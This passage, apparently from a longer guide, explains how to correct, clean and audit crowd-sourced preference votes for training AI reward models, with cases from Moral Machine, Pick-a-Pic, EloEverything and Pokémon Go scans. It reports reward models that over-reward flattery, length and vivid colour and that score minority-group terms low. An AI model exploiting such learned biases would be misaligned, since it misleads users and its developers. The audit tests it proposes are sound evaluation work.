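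Their method fits one model per person, so somebody who played fifty sessions gets no extra say. It doesn't correct for who came to the website. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that averaging also gives the smaller of two groups less than its share of disputes, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose that two groups have unrelated priorities, equally strongly held, and that dilemmas of every kind are equally common. A group that makes up half of the population but only a quarter of the players, like the older people in the example above, would then win about 20% of disputes, because self-selection reduces its share from 50% to 25% and averaging reduces it further.

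Another question is whether votes should decide such things at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that a project meant to describe people's preferences became a proposal for automating decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose and concede that using gender or profession to decide who dies is contentious. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age.

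### The missing third option

Players of the Moral Machine could not answer that gender or age should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. They randomly assigned some participants to choose between two cars, such as one programmed to save men and one programmed to save women. The others could also choose a car that treats both equally.

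Among respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. When the choice was about age, about 80% of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives.

These results are compatible, because people who are almost indifferent can still produce a lopsided forced vote if nearly all of them lean the same way. A reward model trained on votes without a tie button would then learn that saving women matters a great deal.

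In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues argue that the wording made equality too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. On the jaywalking question, 53.1% now preferred to spare the people obeying the law.

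Awad and colleagues also argue that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that the age effect would have vanished if millions had done so. They also published answers from 585,531 players who used sliders to set how much each factor should matter, with equality in the middle. The most common positions still favoured the young, the law-abiding, people over pets and saving more lives. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, in line with the weak effects in the game. Social status was the exception, since players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

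The sliders are useful evidence, but each one started at a position estimated from the player's earlier forced choices, which may have kept players' answers close to those choices. Bigman and Gray's case is strong on gender, fitness and status, but age remains unsettled because the answer changes with the method.

In the half of Bigman and Gray's experiment that had no third option, people who had not chosen to visit a website about driverless cars closely reproduced the Moral Machine's worldwide pattern. This is the most useful result for anyone judging a dataset, because it means the unrepresentative crowd was probably a smaller problem than the missing third option, at least in those two countries. However, Bigman and Gray excluded more than a fifth of their participants for failing attention checks, which may have made the samples less representative.

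### Later surveys

Repeating the whole nine-factor design on representative samples would be extremely expensive, and later studies are narrower. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* set out to replicate the experiment with thousands of people in the United States and Denmark, but two countries are too few to test the three clusters.

*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes about a self-driving car that must either hit a fallen rock, killing its passengers, or swerve, killing pedestrians. People spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. This rose to 89% when the pedestrians were children and fell to 61% when they were jaywalking, so two of the Moral Machine's stronger preferences also appear in a sample that wasn't self-selected. The 78% is harder to compare with the game's weak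 preference for pedestrians, because sparing them in the Swedish survey always meant staying on course, and some people may dislike swerving.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. The car could choose at random, alternate, or always stay on course. All three rules ignore personal features, but only the random choice gives both people an equal chance. When Paulo and colleagues offered these rules as the third option, people mainly preferred to ignore personal features, and liked staying on course best. An organiser who adds a "no difference" button should therefore decide in advance how the model will use those answers.

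Researchers still use the original votes. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, uses 492,921 Moral Machine players as one of its reference groups. It sensibly prompts the model to answer as a user of the website, so a high score means the model imitates those users well, not other people in their countries. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to each country's answers, then treats each country as one voter. This stops countries with many players from dominating, but it hides disagreement within each country.

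### Correcting the votes step by step

The simplest correction is to limit how much any one player counts. If a daily limit hasn't already done this, the organiser can keep all the votes and divide the weight of each by the number its player cast. In the cartoon example, counting all 400 players equally lowers the younger group's share from 90% to 75% and support for cartoons from 66% to 60%. If the organiser caps votes after collecting them, keeping a random selection of each player's votes is better than keeping the earliest, which may come from when the player was still learning the game.

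The next step is to weight the players to match the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the players:

younger: 50% / 75% = 0.67

older: 50% / 25% = 2

This brings support for cartoons down to the correct 50%, but the estimate is less precise because it now relies heavily on 100 older people. The effective number of players, calculated from the weights instead of the vote counts, drops from 400 to 300.

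Weighting gets harder with each trait added. Two genders, six age bands, five levels of education and fifty American states make 3,000 combinations, and a game with 5,000 players will have nobody in many of them. One solution, called raking, adjusts the weights to match the population totals for each trait in turn, and repeats until all the totals fit.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification handles small groups better. The organiser first fits a model that predicts a person's choice from their traits. The model pulls the estimate for each small group towards what similar people chose. Suppose that five players from one group chose cartoons 80% of the time, while the model expects 55% from similar people. With typical settings it might give the group's own votes a fifth of the weight:

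0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60%

The estimate for a group of 500 players would stay close to 80%, because their votes are much better evidence. The second step, post-stratification, predicts a choice for every combination of traits, including those with no players, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people in the census with those traits.

The method can correct a very unrepresentative sample. In 2012 Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled users of the Xbox games console about the American presidential election. About 93% were men, but the corrected estimates were close to those of leading polls. The researchers had also asked users which party they identified with and how they had voted in 2008, and these answers predict a vote far better than age or gender does. Someone collecting preferences between pictures or chatbot answers rarely knows which traits predict taste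 so well.

### Differences nobody recorded

All these corrections assume that, within each group, the players resemble the people who didn't play. Suppose a fifth of people in every age group love games, and they choose cartoons 80% of the time, compared with 40% for everyone else. The population as a whole would choose cartoons 48% of the time. But if game lovers make up three fifths of the players in every age group, the players will choose cartoons 64% of the time. Weighting by age leaves this at 64%, since every age group has the same error, and a more elaborate model of age would do no better.

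If the organiser had asked players how much they like games, weighting could bring the figure back to 48%. The organiser would also need a survey to find out what share of the population loves games, because census data don't include this. If only game lovers play, weighting can't correct the figure even when the trait is recorded perfectly, because there are no votes from anyone else to weight up.

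The sign-up survey should therefore ask about whatever seems likely to affect both whether people play and how they vote. For a picture game, these might be hours spent gaming and experience with image generators. Each extra question will make some people leave, so three or four is probably the limit.

### Recruiting people instead

Organisers can avoid much of this by inviting people instead of relying on whoever turns up. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 language models in about 8,000 conversations. It includes samples built to match the British and American censuses, and links each rating to the person's background and stated values. The models' ranking changed depending on whose ratings were included. People from different groups also tended to raise different topics, so a gap between two groups' ratings may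 partly reflect what they asked about. A fair comparison requires showing both groups the same prompts.

Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, with many prompts judged by several people. Before collecting it, the researchers studied representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. If a model writes two answers with much the same outlook, nobody can vote for a different one, so even a representative crowd will appear to agree. The researchers therefore had the model write sets of answers that expressed different values.

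That remedy is just as useful in a game and needs no new players. PRISM shows that it helps to know who voted, and Community Alignment shows that it helps to give voters options they disagree about. Both cost far more per vote than a game, and their participants still chose to join and were paid. Matching the census on age and gender doesn't make people who take online surveys typical in other ways.

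### A small random sample alongside the game

The best use of a limited budget is to let the game collect most of the votes and show some of the same pairs to a random sample of the population of interest. If that population is an app's users, the organiser can pick accounts at random at little cost. For a whole country, a survey company can invite people from randomly chosen addresses.

If 500 people each judged 40 pairs, each of 200 pairs would get 100 votes. The margin of error for a single pair would be about 10 points, too wide to settle which picture people prefer, but all the pairs together would measure a general preference for cartoons to within about two points. The wording, picture order and choice of buttons should match the game's.

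Comparing the sample with each stage of the correction shows where a gap comes from. In the original example, the figures would be:

| Estimate | Share choosing cartoons |
|---|---|
| All votes in the game | 66% |
| Each player counted equally | 60% |
| Players weighted by age | 50% |
| Random sample | 50% |

Here the keenest players account for 6 points of the error and the players' age for the other 10, so the corrected votes are safe to use. If the figure from the random sample had been 42%, 8 points would remain unexplained. That would mean either that the players differ from other people their age in some way the organiser didn't record, or that the game itself changes how people vote.

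The organiser can tell these apart by randomly assigning half of the sample to play the game, with its points and timer, and the other half to answer plain questions. If the half playing the game chooses cartoons 50% of the time and the other half 42%, the game's design is responsible, and recruiting different players won't fix it. If both halves choose cartoons 42% of the time, the players are unusual. The organiser can then estimate how far they differ on cartoons, bright colours or long answers, and adjust the votes on pairs that only the game covered.

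An average gap of zero can also mislead, because players may overrate cartoons and underrate landscapes, and the two errors cancel out. The organiser should therefore compare the two sets of votes by type of picture as well as overall. Random samples are also partly self-selected, since many people ignore invitations. If only one in ten replies, the bias formula applies to the sample as well as to the game, so money is better spent on reminders for 500 people than on inviting 5,000 and taking whoever answers first.

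## Training a model on players' votes and checking what it learned

Correcting for who played improves the averages, but a model trained on the votes also has to judge outputs that nobody voted on. What it learns depends partly on how the organiser prepares the votes. Pick-a-Pic, the open dataset of users' choices from a free image app, is a good example to follow from start to finish because researchers have trained on it since 2023 and have had time to find its faults.

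### How Pick-a-Pic became a reward model

Users of the app wrote a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or called a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one for the user to compare, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. The developers had also tried showing four images, and two images without a tie button, but users were more engaged and raters agreed more when there were two images and a tie button.

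*Pick-a-Pic* reports that the developers advertised the app on social media and required a Gmail or Discord account. They banned people who made explicit images, ran several copies of the app at once or voted implausibly fast, and at first limited everyone to 1,000 interactions. The app recorded 968,965 choices by 6,394 people. The developers trained their model on an earlier, filtered version of this data with 583,747 choices by 4,375 people, an average of about 133 per person and nearly 16 per prompt.

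The researchers built their reward model, PickScore, from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a text. They adjusted it so that the gaps between its scores fitted the users' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, treating a tie as a 50% chance of either image being chosen. To stop a few popular prompts from dominating, they gave less weight to votes on prompts that had more votes.

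PickScore's developers tested it on 500 user choices about prompts not used in training. A correct prediction earned one point, and a prediction earned half a point if only the user or only the model called a tie. PickScore scored 70.5%, people scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. The developers called this superhuman, but PickScore's lead over people amounts to only about 12 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the original user had wanted from the prompt.

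PickScore was still useful. When it scored 100 images for a prompt, people preferred the highest-scoring one to an ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time.

Other researchers then used the pairs to change image generators directly. Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization to diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Such a model can't easily calculate the probability of a finished image, so the method adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how well the model identifies that noise. The gain on an image is the drop in this error compared with the original model, and

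P(winner over loser) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (gain on winner − gain on loser)))

where k sets how strongly the method reacts to a difference. Training raises this probability for the choices people made. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), the developers of Diffusion-DPO trained Stable Diffusion XL on more than 851,000 pairs. The result looked better and followed prompts more closely than both the original and a larger version with an extra refining model.

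These results are dated because the pictures came from generators that are several generations old, but the dataset is still in use. In February 2026, *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* used version 2 of Pick-a-Pic for its main experiments.

### What newer work found

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected a newer dataset that includes professional photographs and images from recent generators. PickScore, which was trained on the older votes, predicted 65.6% of the choices in this dataset correctly, compared with 76.9% for their reward model, HPSv3. A CLIP model that they trained on the new data reached only 63.5%, so most of HPSv3's advantage came from building on a larger and more modern model rather than from newer data.

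Ma and colleagues also used several reward models to refine images over repeated rounds, keeping the highest-scoring image each time. With PickScore, the colours became too saturated and the images matched the prompt less closely. Pick-a-Pic's developers had noticed that people usually prefer vivid pictures, and repeatedly selecting for a mild preference like this can produce extreme images.

The winning image in a pair may also be bad. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, show Pick-a-Pic winners with distorted details and unnatural colours. To make 512 pairs without votes, they had an old image model repaint the most eye-catching part of professional photographs, usually badly, and counted each original as the winner. They first trained the generator to move towards real photographs, then trained it on these pairs. This matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on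 all six automatic measures for an older generator and on five of six for a newer one. For the newer generator, Diffusion-DPO lowered one measure of image quality from 4.09 to 3.96, probably because the generator already made better pictures than many of the winners it was learning from.

Much of this benefit came from the training method and from choosing good examples, so the result doesn't show that 512 photographs are more useful than 851,000 votes. The largest improvement was in the score from HPSv3, which had learned from the same collection of photographs. When Chen, Deng and colleagues applied their two-stage method to images from Pick-a-Pic, the older generator did better on all four measures of human preference than it had with the photographs. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) similarly scores each of Pick-a-Pic's 1,029,802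 images together with its prompt and keeps only the top 500 as examples.

Some of what looks like noise in Pick-a-Pic is personal taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 631 of its heavier users, scoring each image on 50 visual dimensions and estimating how much weight each user gave each one. Personal weights predicted about 77% of users' held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights shared by everyone, which is about a quarter fewer errors. Predictions improved even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the app kept the winning image on the screen for the next comparison. If one pair went into the training data and the next into the test, the training data already included one of the test images, marked as the user's choice.

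### Removing duplicates

Because the winner stays on the screen, an image that beats five others adds five wins to the dataset, all from one person judging one prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that version 2 has about a million entries but only about 59,000 different prompts, and regrouped the images by prompt instead of treating every pair as separate evidence. An organiser can also give each vote on a popular prompt less weight, as with PickScore.

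The organiser should delete a vote only if it duplicates a single action, for example when a slow connection sends one tap to the server twice. Votes from different players on the same pair are worth keeping because they show how opinion divides. A player's second vote on a pair a few days later is also worth keeping, as a test of consistency, but it shouldn't count as another person's vote. All votes on the same prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the model isn't tested on images it saw in training.

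### When a minority looks careless

Players differ in how much attention they pay, so it makes sense to give careful players more weight. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to do this. Their version estimates a reliability r for each player together with the items' scores:

P(player picks A over B) = r × P + (1 − r) × (1 − P)

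P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. A player with reliability r = 1 votes as the scores predict, one with r = 0.5 votes at random, and one with r = 0 tends to vote the opposite way. A program searches for the scores and reliabilities that make the recorded votes most probable.

The method aims to recover a gold-standard ranking, which makes sense if the question has a right answer. It can give badly wrong results on matters of taste. Suppose 100 players compare colourful pictures with plain ones. Sixty of them choose the colourful picture 80% of the time, and the other forty choose it 20% of the time. Colourful pictures get 56% of the votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. The reliability model can fit the votes better by giving the sixty players r = 1 and the forty r = 0. It then estimates that colourful pictures win at least 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39 or more,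 and treats the forty players' votes for plain pictures as evidence for colourful ones.

If the organiser doesn't allow reliabilities below 0.5, the forty players get 0.5. Their votes then have no effect on the estimate, which is still 80%.

Repeating pairs can help show whether a player's votes reflect taste or carelessness. If the same pairs are shown again a week later, someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice half the time, while players in both groups of the example will repeat theirs 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Twenty repeated pairs are too few to judge one player, but 20 from each of the forty suspects give 800 answers, enough to distinguish 68% from 50% easily. The organiser should therefore estimate reliability from repeated pairs and check questions, then keep those estimates fixed when fitting the scores.

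Bai and colleagues' method is another option, since it treats disagreement as a difference in taste. It adds a shared part and a personal part to get each user's weights, and it penalizes large personal parts so that the weights of people with few votes stay close to the average.

If the dataset doesn't record who cast each vote, an organiser can still look for pictures that divide people. In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis note that an item in the middle of a ranking may leave everyone indifferent or be loved by some and hated by others. Normally, an item wins less often as its opponents get stronger. Their method counts exceptions to this pattern, which suggest that different groups rank the items differently. They tried it on invented words such as "camaz", with 400 people each judging 50 pairs from a list of 1,000 words. That gives only 40 comparisons per word, so some exceptions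 will be due to chance, and the method is better for choosing which items to examine than for showing that people disagree about them.

### Whether to keep contested pairs

Many developers drop pairs on which people disagree. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments on most of their pairs and trained HPSv3 on those with a confidence level above 95%. To qualify, their annotators had to match a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The data are consistent partly because this selection removed people and pairs that would have added disagreement.

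Suppose an organiser collects ten votes on each pair and keeps only the pairs on which at least nine votes agree. This keeps about 74% of pairs that split the population 90 to 10, but only 5% of pairs that split it 60 to 40. The few close pairs that are kept look nearly unanimous. A reward model trained on this data has almost no examples of a close choice, so it may predict large majorities where people are divided.

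The alternative is to train on the share of votes. For a pair that split 60 to 40, the penalty becomes

−0.6 × ln P − 0.4 × ln(1 − P)

which is lowest when P is exactly 0.6. This keeps the disagreement, although the model still can't tell who disagreed. Dropping contested pairs makes more sense when the question nearly has a right answer.

Ties are also worth keeping. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 71,907 of them in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, or about one choice in eight. It also finds many pairs in which the winner has better details but matches the prompt less well, and it filters the data by comparing the two images on several automatic scores. This filtering is reasonable for a developer who wants images that are better in every respect, but it discards the votes that show how users weigh beauty against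 accuracy to the prompt.

### What a test of cleaning methods found

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets of chatbot answers. They trained the same model on each cleaned dataset and scored its new answers with a separate reward model. The best method used six other reward models and removed a vote if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

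| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove votes that one AI judge disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove votes that most of the committee disputes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse votes that most of the committee disputes | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing disputed votes usually worked better than reversing them, and reversing them did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed examples from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so swapping the winner and loser doesn't help.

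These scores may exaggerate the benefit, because reward models both cleaned the data and judged the results. If reward models tend to give blunt answers low scores, the committee will remove votes for blunt answers, and the trained model will score higher even if its users are no happier. Yeh and Li also compared answers using GPT-4o, and found that its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 50. They acknowledge that they can't measure how many good votes the cleaning removed, since nobody knows which votes were wrong.

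To help tell whether cleaning removes mistakes or real preferences, the organiser of a game can show players some of the removed pairs again, for example 300 pairs out of 10,000 removed votes. If players repeat their original choices about as often as they do on pairs that the cleaning kept, it is removing preferences rather than mistakes. The organiser should also compare removal rates between groups. If the cleaning removes 30% of older players' votes and 10% of younger players', it shifts what the model learns towards younger players' tastes, and the organiser will have to recalculate any post-stratification weights.

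### EloEverything and the reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models, including the one that produced Yeh and Li's final scores, with votes from the public. The votes came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or ideas), with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. Visitors can skip a pair or ask for more information, and the site turns their choices into Elo ratings. By January 2025 it had collected 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 items from 12,515 users.

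Christian and colleagues had each reward model score every item on the site as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They then compared each model's ranking with the public's. Kendall's tau averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. A tau of 0.29 means the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models' rankings were closer to one another, with an average tau of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs in the same order.

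Agreement was weaker within the extremes, with a tau of 0.19 among the 100 top items and 0.08 among the bottom 100. The public ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models put it considerably higher. Five of them put "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some of the largest differences concerned nature, technology, sex and identity:

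| Item | Public's rank | Average rank from the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have caused the low scores for sex and identity. Terms for minority groups appear more often in offensive text, so a reward model can learn to give those terms low scores. A test that didn't involve the website's users supports this explanation. When the researchers scored every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies, some terms for minority groups came near the bottom for several models.

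Other gaps may come from the questions. Someone can rank electronics highly because modern life depends on them, but not consider them among the greatest things ever. Website visitors also saw pictures. Some items had very few votes, yet all items count equally in the overall agreement. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six.

The biggest limitation is that Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users. Users cast 144 votes on average, but a small group may have cast most of the votes. If activity was as unequal as in Armchair Commander, the effective number of players would be about 2,100, and it could be much lower. Without user-level data, nobody can weight the users to match a population or check whether "Black people" ranks 203rd because most users put it there or because some rank it very high and others very low.

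Without user-level data, the researchers also can't tell whether a tau of 0.29 is low. With it, they could split the users randomly into two halves and make a ranking from each. A tau of 0.35 between the two rankings would mean that the reward models do almost as well as another group of users, while a tau of 0.80 would mean that they miss a great deal. Splitting the votes at random wouldn't work, because the same enthusiasts would appear in both halves. The finding that the reward models differ from one another doesn't depend on user-level data, so a developer shouldn't assume that one can replace another.

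### An audit with numbers

A developer who has the player numbers can test a dataset much more thoroughly. Suppose 2,000 players of a game have cast 100,000 votes on chatbot answers, and the developer wants to add these votes to existing preference data. The thresholds below are judgment calls, so the developer should set them before seeing any results.

The developer sets aside all the votes of 400 randomly chosen players, along with a fifth of the prompts, and trains a reward model on the other players' votes on the remaining prompts. The developer then measures how accurately the model predicts the 400 players' choices on the unseen prompts, counting every player equally. If accuracy varies between players with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average is about 1.5 points. Pick-a-Pic split its data by prompt but not by person, so a test user's choices on other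 prompts could be in the training data. If accuracy is 74% for players in the training data and 66% for new ones, 66% is the figure to report.

The developer should compare the reward model with a simple rule such as "choose the longer answer". If that rule predicts 65% of players' votes correctly, a reward model that predicts 66% may have learned little more than the rule.

The developer can check the reward model against an independent panel, a random sample of the population of interest like the one described earlier. The panel judges 200 pairs, and none of its votes go into training. The developer then groups the pairs by the reward model's prediction. Where the model predicts an 80% majority, about 80% of the panel should agree. If only 65% do, the players' votes have exaggerated the majority, perhaps because players were rewarded for agreeing or because the developer dropped contested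 pairs. A gap of more than 10 points is a good reason to fix the scoring or the filtering and train again.

**Testing one feature at a time.** Writers take 200 answers and make two new versions of each, one that is longer but adds no information and one that opens by praising the user. The developer scores the originals and both new versions with the reward model. If the longer version scores higher than the original in 130 of 200 pairs, the model favours length 65% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Running the same test on a second reward model, trained without the game's votes, shows whether the votes caused this preference. For pictures, the obvious features to test are brightness and colour.

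The effect of answer order needs a different test. A reward model that scores each answer separately gives the same scores in either order, but an AI judge that reads both together may not. The developer should swap the answers in all 200 pairs and count how often the judge picks a different answer. Among pairs with a clear favourite, a change in more than 10% is too many.

The developer trains one chatbot on the existing data and another on the same data plus the game's votes, with the same settings and three random starts each. A third version, trained with an equal number of extra votes from paid annotators instead, would show whether any gain comes from the game or just from more data. New members of the panel then compare answers from the first two chatbots without knowing which is which. With 1,000 people judging one prompt each, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The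 developer should also check the results for each large group separately, because a gain among younger people can hide a loss among older ones.

The developer should stop using the votes for training if the panel chooses the chatbot trained without them in more than 53% of these comparisons. That result would mean the votes are making the chatbot worse for the people it is meant to serve, even if the reward model predicts players' choices well.

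A win with the panel isn't enough if the votes have raised the reward model's scores for flattery, because the panel may reward flattery too, as people did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If the reward model scores the flattering version higher in 50% of pairs when trained without the game's votes and in 65% when trained with them, the developer should leave the votes out until a corrected version passes the same test.

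## What players must be told and agree to

A player who picks the better of two pictures might be glad to improve the game but unhappy to find their votes used to train another company's model. How an organiser can fairly use the votes depends on what it told players beforehand. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real places to catch cartoon creatures. Its players supplied video for maps, but a game that collects preferences raises the same questions.

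### What Pokémon Go players scanned

In *Reality Blending and PokéStop Scanning Come to Pokémon GO* (2020), Niantic, the developer of Pokémon GO, invited players to film PokéStops, the real landmarks where they collect items. The most advanced players could do this first, and everyone at level 20 or above could take part from September 2020, according to *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (2020).

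Players did not have to scan. On its help page, Niantic describes scanning as a menu option, with a request for the player's agreement the first time. The phone then sent the images, the time and place, its movements and some details of the device. Niantic blurred faces and number plates, and did not offer scanning to child accounts.

Players earned items such as Poké Balls and Max Revives, according to *Pokemon GO players learn they trained delivery bots*. The Pokémon GO website says that ten scans also raised a PokéStop to level 2 and 25 raised it to level 3, which gave bonuses to everyone who visited. Nardi (2026) points out in *Pokemon Go Had Players Capturing More Than They Realized* that Niantic could send players to any place it wanted to map by attaching a task to that place.

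Some press reports put the total at 30 billion scans, which can't be right. Brachmann and Prisacariu wrote in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (2024) that Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week. At that rate, 30 billion would take more than 500 years. Each scan contained hundreds of images, so the figure makes sense as a count of images, as Gioino reports in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (2026).

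### How the stated purpose grew

In a 2020 announcement, Niantic told players that their scans would improve the game's augmented reality (AR), which places virtual objects in the camera's view. Snorlax, for example, might find a good patch of grass to nap on. The announcement also mentioned future apps and headsets. On a page about rewards, Niantic told players they would help it deliver new types of AR experiences. Niantic's *Privacy Policy* (2023) gave the same goal and treated scanning as something players consented to. None of these passages mentioned training AI models.

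By November 2024 the plan was much broader. Brachmann and Prisacariu described a large AI model of real places, built partly from players' scans, with uses in robotics and logistics as well as games. An editor's note said that scanning was optional and that just playing the game did not train a model. Two days after the announcement, someone asked Brian McClendon, a senior Niantic executive, whether armed forces might buy the model. 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’* reports that he could see that happening but said that using the model to add to war would be a problem.

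In May 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund ultimately owns, and its mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial. In its new privacy policy, Niantic Spatial (2025) listed training AI models as one of its uses of scans, after blurring and other steps to anonymise them.

The terms of service that Niantic (2025) published that month treated scans differently from other uploads. Players licensed Niantic to use ordinary content in running its own services, but the licence for scans also covered the products of any company that Niantic gave the scans to. The scan licence was perpetual and continued after a player closed their account. Niantic could change the terms by posting a new version, and continuing to play counted as accepting it.

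These terms don't show what players had agreed to in 2020. *Pokémon Go*, an article from the United Nations intellectual property agency, WIPO, reports that an older licence for Niantic's earlier game Ingress was already transferable. Few players would have noticed such a clause anyway. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause that promised their first-born child as payment.

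### The drone reports

Niantic Spatial used the scans to build a visual positioning system, which works out where a camera is from what it sees. Gioino reports that Coco Robotics is adopting it for a fleet of about 1,000 delivery robots. Vantor (2025), a mapping company with defence and intelligence customers, announced a partnership to combine the system with its own software for aircraft, so that drones, vehicles and people on the ground could share coordinates where GPS is jammed. The announcement did not mention game scans. Niantic Spatial listed "a soldier-borne device" among the possible users in a Q&A about the project.

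In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw connected the scans to the drones. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026) summarises Trouw's findings. Vantor denied that it would use the game's data directly, but would not say whether the model it planned to use had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial had earlier said that the scans helped train an "early version" of its model. Floris De Hingh, a player who had scanned the inside of his flat, said "I was just playing a game," according to DroneXL (2026).

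In response, Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that players had volunteered the scans under the terms in place at the time, that its agreement with Vantor did not include sharing them, and that scanning had ended as part of the game's move to Scopely. It also said that the scans were one component of the training, and that the resulting models were not a copy of the scans and could not be used to access them.

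This doesn't answer the main objection. Someone who doesn't want to help guide military drones probably won't care whether the video files change hands if a model trained on them guides the drones. But Trouw didn't prove that this has happened. Schenck (2026), in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*, found nothing that directly ties Vantor's work to the players' scans, and the scans may have contributed little to the current model. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at TU Delft, told Trouw that nobody can easily trace a model's abilities back to particular data. The company could largely settle the matter by publishing a list of the datasets used to train each version. Any organiser who trains on players' votes should keep such a list from the start.

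The players' complaint is stronger than the evidence about drones. They chose to film landmarks and could have guessed that Niantic would use the footage to make maps, but a sentence about Snorlax gave them no reason to expect that it would also be used for robots.

### What other collections tell people

Zhou told players of Armchair Commander that their labels would be used in "this study", then released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it commercially and can't be revoked. The paper doesn't mention telling players about the release, checking their ages or letting them withdraw votes. "This study" is a narrow description of a dataset that anyone can train on, although the risk to players is small because the records contain little more than votes on pictures and a player number.

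Zooniverse, which hosts Galaxy Zoo and Old Weather, asks volunteers for very broad permission to use their contributions to advance research, which requires a lot of trust. Under the European Citizen Science Association's ten principles, from 2015, projects should tell volunteers how their data are being used, credit them in the results, and consider confidentiality and data sharing. Pokémon Go players received in-game items, but they had to learn from the news that their data were being used for delivery robots.

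Arena's users share more than votes, because they also write the questions. In its early terms, Arena asked users not to enter private information and reserved the right to publish their conversations under an open licence. By 2025, it told users in a notice on the site that their conversations and some personal information would go to the AI developers and might become public. The notice is much clearer than Niantic's description of its scans, but a user asking about a medical problem may not think about it.

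Replacing names with numbers doesn't make such text anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with the names removed, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches. A record that somebody preferred a picture of an alien is far safer to publish than a conversation about a divorce.

### What European law asks of a designer

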